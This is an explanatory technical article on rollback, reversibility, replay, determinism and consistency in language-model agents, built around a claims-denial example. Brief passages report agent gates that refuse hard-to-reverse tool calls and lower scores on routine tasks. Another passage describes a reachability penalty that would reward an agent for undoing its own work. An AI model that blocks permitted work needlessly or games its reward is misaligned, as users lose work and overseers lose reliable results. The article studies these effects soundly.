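# Rollback, reversibility, determinism and consistency in AI decision systems

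## What undo, replay, determinism and consistency mean

Rollback, reversibility, determinism and consistency are properties of software that makes or carries out decisions. Rollback returns a system to a state it recorded earlier. Reversibility describes whether, and how completely, a single action can be undone. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and settings. A consistent one reaches the same decision when a case is repeated or reworded.

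Engineers dealt with most of these problems long before language models. A database transaction either takes effect completely or rolls back completely. When a process spans several systems that share no such mechanism, engineers write the correcting steps in advance, a design called a saga. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) returns to both ideas because firms now put learned components inside processes of this kind. A learned component, such as a language model, is a part whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it as rules. An agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps, such as editing files, calling other services or moving money.

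For example, an insurer might use an agent to handle household claims. A policyholder claims $4,200 for water damage. The agent reads the claim file, concludes that a pipe had leaked for months, and denies the claim under an exclusion for gradual leaks. It changes the claim's status in the insurer's database from "open" to "denied", sends the policyholder a letter, and posts a ledger entry releasing the $4,200 the insurer had set aside. A week later, an adjuster reads in the plumber's report that the pipe burst in a single night. Can the insurer undo what the agent did? If it ran the agent again on the same file, would the agent deny the claim again?

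### How a language model arrives at "denied"

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula. If token *i* has score *y<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

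$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and starts the next step from the longer text.

Suppose the letter so far reads "Your claim is" and the next token can only be "denied", with a score of 2, or "approved", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, "denied" has a probability of 73%. That probability falls to 62% at temperature 2 and rises to 88% at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. A model usually writes a lot of reasoning before the verdict, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word early on can change what the letter says.

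Many developers have set temperature to 0 to make a model's output deterministic, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at that setting only as "mostly deterministic". Some of the strongest current models no longer offer this setting, so an insurer that builds on them cannot turn off random sampling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a model card for an earlier version, says temperature must be 1.0 or unset.

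Even where it can, some variation remains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intentional randomness (the draw) from implementation randomness (small numerical differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic).

### Three things to roll back

The insurer has three things it might return to an earlier state, and returning any one of them leaves the others where they are.

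One is the agent's working memory, which holds the claim file as the agent has read it, its notes and its tools' answers. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls this the epistemic state and says that software can always roll it back, because it is data that a program can cut off at any earlier point. A checkpoint is a saved copy of state to which a system can later return. If the insurer saved one just before the agent decided that the leak was gradual, the agent can start again from there with no trace of the mistaken conclusion, but the policyholder will still have the letter.

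The outside world, which Zhai and colleagues call the world state, is a separate matter. How much of it the insurer can roll back depends on which actions the agent took.

The deployed model version can also be rolled back. If the insurer blames an update for the bad denial, it can put last month's model back into service. That changes how the agent decides future claims but doesn't reverse earlier denials. The old version must also still be available. AWS gives June 9, 2027 as the earliest end-of-life date for a model launched on June 9, 2026. Switching models partway through a case can also lose earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.1 cannot read the reasoning that Claude Fable 5.2 produced earlier in a conversation. The request doesn't fail, but the service drops that reasoning and the older model continues without it.

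Writers differ in how much they include in "rollback". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a return to a checkpoint together with corrective actions for whatever the agent has already done outside the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and that count combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing a payment or deletion. It is clearer to use "rollback" only for the return to a recorded state and other words for correcting effects outside the system.

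### Restoring, compensating, or neither

Restoration undoes an action so that the affected state is exactly as it was before. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

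The claim's status passes all three tests for a few seconds, because the database holds the old value, the agent has permission to write it, and nobody outside has seen the new one. Once the letter goes out, the insurer can still set the field back to "open", but that doesn't reverse the consequences of the denial. Rollback can also damage the insurer's own records. If the adjuster has added a note since the denial, returning the whole file to its earlier state deletes the note. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat the survival of later legitimate work as a separate test from whether the old state was restored.

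Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. For example, accountants normally correct a posted ledger entry by posting a second one that reverses it, rather than erasing the first. This corrects the balance but leaves both entries on the books.

The letter is an external effect, a change outside the system's control, like a payment that another bank has accepted. Researchers disagree about how to classify it. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) uses nearly the same example, a cancellation message after a wrong notification. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because nobody can take back what a reader has learned.

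Both views have some merit, and the claims agent shows where they differ. If the policyholder gets a correction the next morning, she has lost only a night's sleep. But a correction is far from enough if she has meanwhile taken out an expensive loan to pay the plumber, or if the letter went to the wrong address with her medical details in it. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects or adequately compensate for them, and inspecting the software can't settle what counts as adequate.

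### Running it again and playing it back

The adjuster now wants to see how the denial came about. She can run the agent again on the same file, which is called re-execution, though the result may differ. Or the insurer can use log replay, which reproduces the original run from the recorded model and tool outputs without calling the model again.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each request to the model, along with the response, under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the request's content. During replay, whenever the surrounding program makes a request with the same hash, it gets the stored response. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) starts from the same principle that if every input that could vary is recorded, including the model's output, the ordinary code around the model will repeat the same steps. The adjuster would see the agent read the file, skip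 the plumber's report and write "denied", as it did a week ago, but she would not learn whether it would do so again on a new run.

Only re-execution can answer that, and the answer applies only to the current model and inputs. *NovaFabric* (2026) says that re-running a prompt next month "is a new experiment". The provider may have changed the model behind the same name, and the claim file now includes the adjuster's note. The terminology can be confusing here too, because Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses "replay" for a repeated execution that one then compares with the records.

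A deterministic system gives the same result when re-executed on the same input, so whether a system is deterministic depends on what counts as the input. The adjuster thinks of the input as the claim file, but the model may also get a system prompt, standing instructions the user never sees, that includes the current date. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports identical outputs across repeated runs once the researchers held that date fixed.

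Other people's requests can also affect a result, because a server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the numbers each request gets. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concludes that the server can still be called deterministic, because the same full set of requests always gives the same results, even though each user sees results that vary. Such a server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. With batch invariance, the insurer's file would give the same numbers at noon, in a batch with forty others, as at three in the morning.

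### Four levels at which two runs can match

"The same result" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from leaving open which.

| Level | What has to match | Two runs on the burst-pipe claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | Every number the model computes | "Denied" has exactly the same probability, to the last digit |
| Text | Every character of the output | The two letters are identical |
| Decision | The outcome that later steps use | Both runs deny, in different words |
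| Distribution of decisions | How often each outcome occurs over many runs | This week and last, about nine runs in ten deny |

If runs always match at one level, they match at every level below it in the table. Matching at a lower level doesn't guarantee matching at a higher one, and the gap between the two match rates can be large. Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times at temperature 0 on 250 multiple-choice questions about humorous edits of band and film names. All ten runs chose the same answer on 95.2% of the questions, but no question got the same text from all ten.

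A model can repeat its decision without reproducing its output exactly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models that pick one of two options and attach a probability to the choice, sending 50 test items twice to each of five hosted models. Four models repeated every choice and the fifth repeated 96% of them, though the probabilities could shift slightly between calls. These shifts are harmless if the insurer uses only the choice. But if it sends every denial below 80% probability to a human, a claim near that threshold may get human review on one run and not on the next.

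The insurer therefore has to decide which differences matter. Mandl and colleagues formalize this. Let π pick out the properties of a result that later steps use, here perhaps the verdict, the policy clause and the amount. Two results *y* and *y′* are equivalent for the process if π(*y*) = π(*y′*), however different the letters look. π needs to be chosen carefully, because two results can share a verdict and still differ in a way that matters. In one of Khatchadourian's simulated cases, an agent decided in three runs to quarantine a trade record with a negative price, but in only one of them had it also called the tool for escalating to a human.

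An agent's overall distribution of decisions can stay steady even when its decision on a single case varies between runs. Khatchadourian calculates how likely repeated testing is to miss this variation. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9<sup>k</sup> + 0.1<sup>k</sup>, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. An insurer that tests the burst-pipe claim three times will probably conclude that its agent always denies it.

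### Consistency

Consistency is agreement among a system's decisions, both across repeated runs and across different inputs. The agent should reach the same decision whether the policyholder writes that the pipe "burst" or "gave way". It should also not contradict itself. If it accepts that the policy covers sudden bursts and that this was a sudden burst, it cannot cite the exclusion for gradual leaks.

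*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" more narrowly, for repeated runs under identical conditions, and covers rewording under robustness. Its measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that fails every time scores 1.

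That last figure is valid because consistency and correctness are different things. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) says that a run can likewise be "deterministic and wrong, or correct and non-reproducible". *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a study of financial agents, adds that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact each time, as the claims agent would if it never opened the plumber's report. A fully deterministic agent could also decide differently when the same claim is reworded, for example by approving every claim that contains "burst" and denying every one that contains "gave way".

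### What people want these properties for

People who want to limit damage are asking for reversibility. The insurer wants to reopen the claim, reverse the ledger entry and correct the letter before the policyholder acts on it. If the fault lies in a new model version, the insurer also wants to roll that version back so that the agent does not repeat the mistake on the next thousand files.

The first step in finding the cause of an error is log replay. Chawla and Koul (2026) argue in *Chronicle* that a developer has to reproduce a failure, such as an agent paying a wrong refund or deleting the wrong file, before correcting it. Their system can also run one changed part live while it serves the rest from the record. The insurer could keep the recorded reasoning about the leak and test whether a new check, such as one that blocks any denial until the agent has opened every document, would have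 stopped the denial. To learn whether the denial was a fluke or would recur often, the insurer needs to re-execute the run many times and examine the distribution of results.

An auditor needs a complete and trustworthy record. Mandl and colleagues hold that traceability does not require repeating the model's run exactly, as long as the record shows how the new state came from the old one and why the process accepted it. Consistency also helps auditors, according to Rabanser and colleagues, because an agent that takes a different path each time is harder to audit for compliance.

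The policyholder who contests the denial also needs that record to see the grounds for the decision, and she needs the insurer to be able to restore what she lost or compensate her. Determinism is of little direct use to her, because a rerun that repeats the denial doesn't change her situation.

Treating like cases alike requires decisions to be consistent across claimants and across wordings. Rabanser and colleagues warn that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. If her neighbour's pipe burst on the same night under the same policy, the two letters may differ in every sentence, but the verdicts should be the same, and neither should depend on how many other requests the server was handling.

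## Which actions can be undone in theory, and what that is worth

The most exact definition of an undoable action comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Researchers in that field describe a state as the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it adds or deletes. Write *a*[*s*] for the state that follows when action *a* runs in state *s*. The action is reversible in *s* if some sequence of further actions, π, leads back to where things started:

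$$\pi[a[s]] = s$$

*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) also uses two stricter versions of reversibility. An action is uniformly reversible over a set of states if the same sequence of actions undoes it for every state in the set. It is universally reversible if, in every state where it can run, some sequence undoes it.

Even with a single database field, every individual change can be reversible without there being one undo step that works for all of them. Suppose a claim can be "open" or "under review", and the insurer's agent has a tool that sets the status to "denied" whatever it was before. Somebody can reverse any one denial by setting the field back to the right value, but no single undo step works for all denials, because the field no longer shows which status the claim had. A tool that runs only when the status is "open" doesn't have this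 problem. Morak and colleagues restate a general theorem that one fixed sequence can undo an action everywhere only if neither the action nor the sequence touches anything that the action's preconditions haven't already fixed. If a tool overwrites a value without checking it, the old value can be recovered only from a record kept elsewhere.

Checking reversibility by computer is hard in general. Take any planning problem, add one action that leads from a dummy state to the problem's start, and add another that leads from its goal back to the dummy state. The first action is reversible exactly when the goal is reachable, so checking reversibility is at least as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, had already shown that checking whether an action can be undone in a reasonably short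 sequence of steps is harder than finding a plan of similar length. The 2026 paper adds that for general rules, covering any number of objects and any logical condition on the starting state, the question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. With a fixed list of objects, a program can always find the answer, though the memory it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the description. These results describe worst cases, so an engineer can still see that "reopen" undoes "deny", but shouldn't expect a tool that can certify every system.

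The actions discussed so far each have one certain outcome, but *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) considers actions that can have several. An action is weakly reversible if the undo might work, and strongly reversible if the undo is guaranteed to work eventually. The paper's example is airing a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window afterwards may break it, and nothing in the example can mend a broken window, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window is safe to close once the door is shut, airing the room is strongly reversible, provided the door is closed first. An agent that has to undo its own actions faces a similar problem, because its corrective steps may go wrong.

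All of these definitions cover only the facts included in the model. If those facts don't include what the policyholder has read, reopening the claim counts as a perfect restoration.

### Sagas

A database can roll back an unfinished transaction cleanly because it has kept the changes hidden from everyone else. That works for a few milliseconds, but a claim can take weeks, and locking the file for that long would stop other people from working. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such long-lived transactions into a series of short ones so that other work can run in between. The system guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

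The insurer could write its denial as a saga of three steps: change the status, post the ledger entry, and send the letter. If the mail service rejects the letter, the system posts a reversing entry and then reopens the claim, undoing the newest step first. Putting the letter last makes sense because it is the hardest to take back. The drawback is that other people can see and use the intermediate results before the saga finishes.

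An adjuster who reads the plumber's report a week later has a different problem, because by then every step has succeeded. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) addresses this case, in which the system detected no error in a transaction but outside facts later showed that it was a mistake. Meanwhile, other transactions have read its results. Erasing it would mean erasing those transactions too, then any that had read their results, and so on, which is known as cascading aborts. Compensation avoids this by leaving the later work in place.

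An everyday example is a shop taking back a purchase. The sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether to cancel that order and whether to give cash or store credit, so a programmer often has to write the compensating action by hand.

Korth and colleagues judge a compensation by comparing its outcome with a hypothetical history in which the later transactions ran and the mistaken one never did. Suppose the insurer holds $100,000 in reserves. The denial releases $4,200, a clerk adds $500 for another claim, and the insurer then reverses the denial. The balance is $100,500, as it would have been without the denial. Now suppose that instead of the clerk's entry, a monthly program moved 1% of the balance to another account. It would move $958 instead of $1,000, and the reversal would leave $99,042 in reserves instead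 of $99,000. The reversing entry is correct in both cases, but the second balance is wrong because the amount transferred depended on the mistaken denial.

### What "Revisable by Design" proves

Zhai and colleagues carry these ideas over to language-model agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. They sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Definition in words | Their examples |
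|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, which deletion undoes |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | Has no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting unique data that has no backup |

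Their Irreversibility Cost Principle covers past actions that conflict with the user's new wishes. An idempotent action leaves nothing to undo. Undoing a reversible action costs as much as performing its inverse, which is typically little. Compensating for a compensable action always has a positive cost, and an irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new wishes in full. They conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility", and that no improvement in the model can change this.

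The reasoning behind that last claim is sound, but it applies only after the agent has acted. Once the letter has gone out, some sequence of calls, apologies and corrections leads to an acceptable outcome with the least effort and expense. A poor model may miss that sequence, but even a brilliant one can't improve on it, because the minimum depends on the agent's tools and on the policyholder. Zhai and colleagues list deferring irreversible steps among the ways to reduce the effort and expense, and a better planner can do that. A better model can also ask before it sends the letter, or open the plumber's report.

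How much of the principle is a discovery, and how much is already in the definitions? The proof is five sentences long and says that each case follows directly from the definitions. Mostly it does. If an irreversible action is one that nothing can make good, then nothing can make it good. Where the proof needs more than the definitions supply, it has gaps:

- The definition of a compensable action doesn't mention cost. The proof says that compensation has a nonzero cost "by definition", but a hotel booking that the guest can cancel free of charge, leaving only a line in the hotel's log, fits the definition and may cost next to nothing.
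- An action whose compensation is merely too expensive counts as irreversible. The principle then says that no compensation exists, which is a stronger claim.
- The formula for the idempotent class says that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that condition. An engineer who sorted tools by the formula, and not by the accompanying words, would put deletion in the class that never needs rollback.

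The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent that can read files, set a status, post ledger entries and send letters has a ratio of 0.5. Zhai and colleagues conclude from this that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are neither idempotent nor reversible. That doesn't follow, because the ratio doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool. If the agent above reads twenty documents and sends one letter, only one of its 21 steps is such an action, but the formula gives more than ten. In one of the paper's own runs, with a ratio of 0.25, only one of the nine steps before the user's change of mind needed compensation, while the formula gives almost seven.

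The theory also implies that the agent should restart just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new wishes. If the agent must go back past the conflict, and going back further always wastes more work and requires more compensation, this restart point minimizes both. The rule works well when a user decides to have an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner, but less well for correcting the agent's own errors. The claims agent's error was a thought, its conclusion that the leak was gradual, rather than an action. Restarting it just before the first conflicting action would leave that conclusion in its notes. The published algorithm also undoes actions from oldest to newest, the opposite of a saga. This order fails whenever a later action depends on an earlier one.

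In experiments with simulated tools, the rule saved work. Over 144 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, against 11.41 for starting over, and a second model acting as judge scored the results about equally (3.07 for the rule and 3.17 for starting over, out of 5). With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule discarded a similar number of steps (1.00), but quality fell to 2.07. Zhai and colleagues take the similar step counts as confirmation that the amount of wasted work doesn't depend on the model. But in every run the user's change arrived right after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so the design would produce about one wasted step with any model. Undoing the right step is also of little use if the agent can't then carry out the new plan. With Haiku, the rule scored no better than ignoring the user's change altogether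 (2.08).

### Resets and reachability in reinforcement learning

Before language-model agents, researchers faced the same problem in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They could easily restart a simulation, but someone had to pick up a robot that had fallen over.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, or learned rules for choosing actions, together. One did the task and the other returned the robot to its starting position. The second policy also learned to estimate how well it could get back from any given situation. Before each step of the task, the software checked this estimate and, if it was below a threshold, aborted the attempt and handed control to the reset policy. This reduced the number of times a person had to step in. Because the estimate is learned, it is least reliable in situations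 the robot has seldom been in, which is where a safeguard matters most. The method therefore trained several estimates and used their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) looked at damage to the surroundings. Their relative reachability penalty reduces an agent's reward when its actions put states out of reach that would otherwise have stayed within reach. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is the current state, *s′<sub>t</sub>* is a baseline state for comparison, and *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, the penalty is proportional to

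$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where *S* is the set of all states. In a world with four states, all within easy reach from the baseline, an action that cuts off one of them for good gives a value of 1/4.

The agent's incentives depend heavily on the baseline its actions are compared with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including a person eating their lunch. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing all along, the agent may have a reason to undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. It can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each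 action with doing nothing at that one step.

Both lines of work have successors. Averaging over every possible state is impractical outside toy worlds, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) replaced states with a set of auxiliary goals and penalized changes in the agent's ability to achieve them. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the other line from learned resets through two 2021 papers. In one, Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated from experience which of two situations tends to come first, reasoning that events that only occur in one order are probably hard to reverse. In the other, Thananjeyan and colleagues handed control to a recovery policy when a learned estimate of risk rose too high.

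POLAR, which is for language-model agents, relies on a person to write down how each tool's effects can be reversed, rather than learning this. The scale runs from an exact inverse to an external side effect, which scores 0. Before a call that would change something, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, gives that sequence the score of its weakest step, and refuses the call if the score is below 0.80. Anyone can inspect the reason for a refusal, which is hard to do with a learned estimate. But the check is only as good as what the person wrote down, and Kang and colleagues say that finding a sequence that should undo a call doesn't prove that recovery would succeed.

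### Option value

In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests and wild rivers worked on how much the ability to undo a decision is worth. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry introduced what is now called quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

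Take a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Clearing it now brings a known income, *D*<sub>0</sub> in this period and *D*<sub>1</sub> in the next. Keeping it brings *V*<sub>0</sub> now and an unknown *V*<sub>1</sub> later, which might be large if the forest turns out to contain something valuable. A conventional analysis compares *D*<sub>0</sub> + *D*<sub>1</sub> with *V*<sub>0</sub> plus the average of *V*<sub>1</sub>. But an owner who waits can find out what *V*<sub>1</sub> is and then take the better of the two, so the expected value of waiting is

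$$E_W = V_0 + E[\max(V_1, D_1)]$$

The expected value of waiting, *E<sub>W</sub>*, can't be lower than the value of committing to preservation forever, and it is higher if there is any chance that farming will turn out to be the better use. Quasi-option value is the amount by which *E<sub>W</sub>* exceeds the better of the two commitments. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn something before taking that step, but it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

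The same reasoning applies to deleting data. Suppose an agent can free up storage worth 10 by permanently deleting some files. There is a 5% chance that somebody will need them later, in which case the loss is 1,000. The agent could instead archive the files, which costs 2 for storage and 5 for any restoration.

| Choice | Files never needed | Files needed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | 10 | −990 | −40 |
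| Delete recoverably | 8 | 3 | 7.75 |
| Leave the files alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recoverable deletion beats leaving the files alone by 7.75. This is the value of the option, because a sensible operator who couldn't archive the files wouldn't delete them. The gain over permanent deletion is 47.75, which overstates that value.

Permanent deletion is better only if 10 − 1,000*p* is greater than 8 − 5*p*, where *p* is the probability that somebody needs the files. That means *p* must be below 2/995, or about 0.2%. To justify permanent deletion, the operator therefore needs good grounds for believing that fewer than one set of files in 500 will ever be needed. This doesn't take a precise estimate of *p*, but it is hard to be so sure when an agent is deleting what it judges to be clutter.

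The example assumes that every restoration works and comes in time. Let *q* be the share of cases in which it does, with the full loss of 1,000 in the rest. Recoverable deletion is then worth

$$8 - p\,[5q + 1000(1 - q)]$$

With *p* still at 5%, archiving the files beats leaving them alone only if *q* is above about 84%. An archive that deletes its contents after 30 days is a poor safeguard for records that people consult once a year, at tax time. As economists point out about learning, a delay has no value if it ends before the new information arrives.

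Estimates from real decisions vary widely. The OECD reports one study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value favoured conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuation right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price they put on giving up a year's chance to learn was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

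Holding back may do harm because the world keeps changing in the meantime, even though all this seems to favour caution. Classical planning usually assumes that whatever an action doesn't affect stays as it was, so doing nothing is always harmless in the model. A reachability penalty that compares each action with inaction likewise never penalizes inaction.

Suppose a hospital monitor detects a pattern that signals a cardiac arrest 5% of the time. Calling the emergency team counts as a loss of 5, and missing a real arrest counts as a loss of 1,000. If the system calls every time, the loss is 5 per alarm. If it waits for a confirmation that comes too late, the expected loss is 50. The call is also irreversible, because the team cannot recover the time it spends responding. A rule that blocks irreversible actions would therefore prevent unnecessary calls but allow missed arrests, which are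 far more harmful.

In climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs during a delay is also irreversible, so the OECD counts both. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay often gradually reduces the benefits of acting, and sometimes removes the chance to act. The question for a designer is therefore whether waiting will produce useful information before it causes harm.

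Refusals can also make agents worse at routine tasks. Kang and colleagues tested their gate with six models in three simulated customer-service settings, and the average task score rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Weaker models handling airline bookings tended to improve; llama-3.1-8b rose from 0.291 to 0.473. The scores measure task performance, not how much harm the gate prevented, so some of the losses may have been worth accepting. The results suggest that blocking hard-to-reverse actions hurts task performance more when the agent would usually have been right.

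### Whether an undo button breeds carelessness

People may be less careful to avoid mistakes they know they can undo. An operator might approve an agent's deletions without reading the list, or give it a job that nobody would otherwise trust it with. This is conjecture, but the deletion example shows how careless people would have to become to outweigh the benefit of being able to undo mistakes.

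If restoration always works, carelessness can't wipe out the gain on those figures, because deleting even files that somebody needs leaves a net benefit of 3. If restoration fails one time in ten, recoverable deletion does worse than leaving the files alone once *p* rises above about 7.7%. Carelessness would only have to raise the share of deleted sets that somebody needs from one in twenty to one in thirteen. If the operator would otherwise have deleted the files permanently, at a 5% risk, *p* would have to reach 46% before the undo button made things worse. The objection is therefore much stronger when an undo button leads people to automate something they had been leaving alone than when it makes an existing practice safer.

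The calculation also assumes that whoever reverses a decision bears the cost of the mistake. The insurer can reopen a claim for almost nothing, but the policyholder may be paying interest on the loan she took out for the plumber. If the insurer counts only its own costs, being able to reverse a decision cheaply gives it less reason to get it right the first time.

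## How replay and rollback depend on determinism

An undo step needs a record of what to undo, and a crash can destroy that record. Engineers had ways of recovering from crashes decades before there were agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides them into two groups. In the simpler group, a program periodically saves a checkpoint to storage that survives a crash, then restarts from the latest one, losing any work done since. In the other, the program also logs every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message or a clock reading. After a crash, it returns to the checkpoint, receives the logged events again in their original order, and recomputes everything else.

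Suppose a ledger program saves a checkpoint with a balance of $100. One message then adds $20 and a second adds 10%, which makes $132, but the machine crashes before the new balance is saved. The program can recompute it from the checkpoint and the two messages, but it also needs their order, because reversing them gives $130.

In general, if *s<sub>k</sub>* is the program's state and *e<sub>k</sub>* the next logged event, then

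$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k, e_k)$$

and the program can get back to any state for which it has an earlier checkpoint and every event since. This requires *f* to give the same result each time. The survey calls this the piecewise deterministic assumption: between logged events, the program runs deterministically. Two parts of a program that race to write to the same memory can break it, because the log doesn't show which of them got there first.

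The method also works for language models, because it doesn't require outside inputs to be predictable. If the insurer logs the model's answers the same way it logs customers' messages, only the code around the model has to be deterministic.

### Cascading rollback and output commit

Recovery gets harder when several programs exchange messages. Suppose the claims agent sends a separate payments agent an instruction at 12:05 to release $4,200, then crashes and returns to its noon checkpoint. The payments agent now holds an instruction that the claims agent has no record of sending. To make their records consistent, the payments agent also has to go back to before 12:05, and so does any program it has since sent messages to. If every program saves checkpoints on its own schedule, the rollbacks can spread until all of them are back at the start, which engineers call the domino effect.

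Programs can avoid cascading rollbacks by saving their checkpoints together. Replaying events from a log also avoids them. Given the same events, the claims agent sends the same instruction at the same point, so the payments agent doesn't have to roll back. This is no longer guaranteed if the framework calls the model again instead of using its logged answer.

Some recipients of a system's output can't roll back. The survey's examples are a printer that has printed a character and a cash machine that has paid out money. Dealing with them is called the output commit problem. The standard rule is that before any output leaves the system, the system must make sure it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. This prevents the system from restarting without a record of the output and then contradicting it, though the output itself still can't be reversed.

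Following the rule takes time. Pessimistic logging, which writes each event to storage before the program acts on it, slows the program but lets it send output at once. A program that writes events later runs faster, but must wait for the log to catch up before sending output. All the commercial message-logging systems in the survey used pessimistic logging because it makes recovery simpler. A system that uses checkpoints without a log must either save a checkpoint of the whole system before each output, which is very slow, or risk behaving differently after a restart from what outsiders have already seen.

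### Rewind, repair, replay

Crash recovery assumes that the machine failed and the program was right, so even perfect recovery brings back any mistake in the program. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server built to recover from such mistakes. Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter, and for two days it deletes good mail without notifying the senders. Restoring a backup would bring back the old filter but lose two days of messages. Brown and Patterson's system first rewinds everything, including the operating system, to an earlier snapshot. The administrator then repairs the filter, and the system replays the two days of logged requests, this time letting the good mail through.

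Replay works after a repair because the log records what users asked the server to do, not what the faulty server did in response. The repaired server can still carry out a request such as "Delete this message" if it can tell which message the user meant. Message numbers on a mail server can change, so Brown and Patterson gave each message a permanent identifier.

Replay can also change things that users have already seen. The system compares what it first showed each user with what the replay produces, and if a message has vanished or changed, it usually leaves an explanation in the mailbox. When the server rejects incoming mail, it sends the sender a provisional notice at once but waits about four hours before sending the final one, which gives the administrator time to fix a wrong rejection. Once the final notice has gone out, replay won't deliver the message, because the sender may already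 have acted on the notice.

The logging added 484 milliseconds to the median session for reading mail and took up an estimated 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 users. Rewinding a server with 10,000 accounts took almost ten minutes. Replay processed requests about 1.3 times as fast as they arrived at peak load, so a full day of peak traffic would take about 18 hours to replay.

An insurer could use the same method if a faulty update had stopped its claims agent from reading attachments. It would rewind the claims database by a week, fix the fault, and rerun the week's 1,000 claims. Suppose the fix changes 20 decisions, but another 5% would change on any rerun because the model is nondeterministic. The insurer then sees about 70 changes and can't tell which ones the fix caused. It could reduce this noise by reusing the logged answer wherever the fix left the model's input unchanged, and rerunning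 the model only on claims with attachments. That won't help if the fix is a new system prompt, because a new prompt changes every input.

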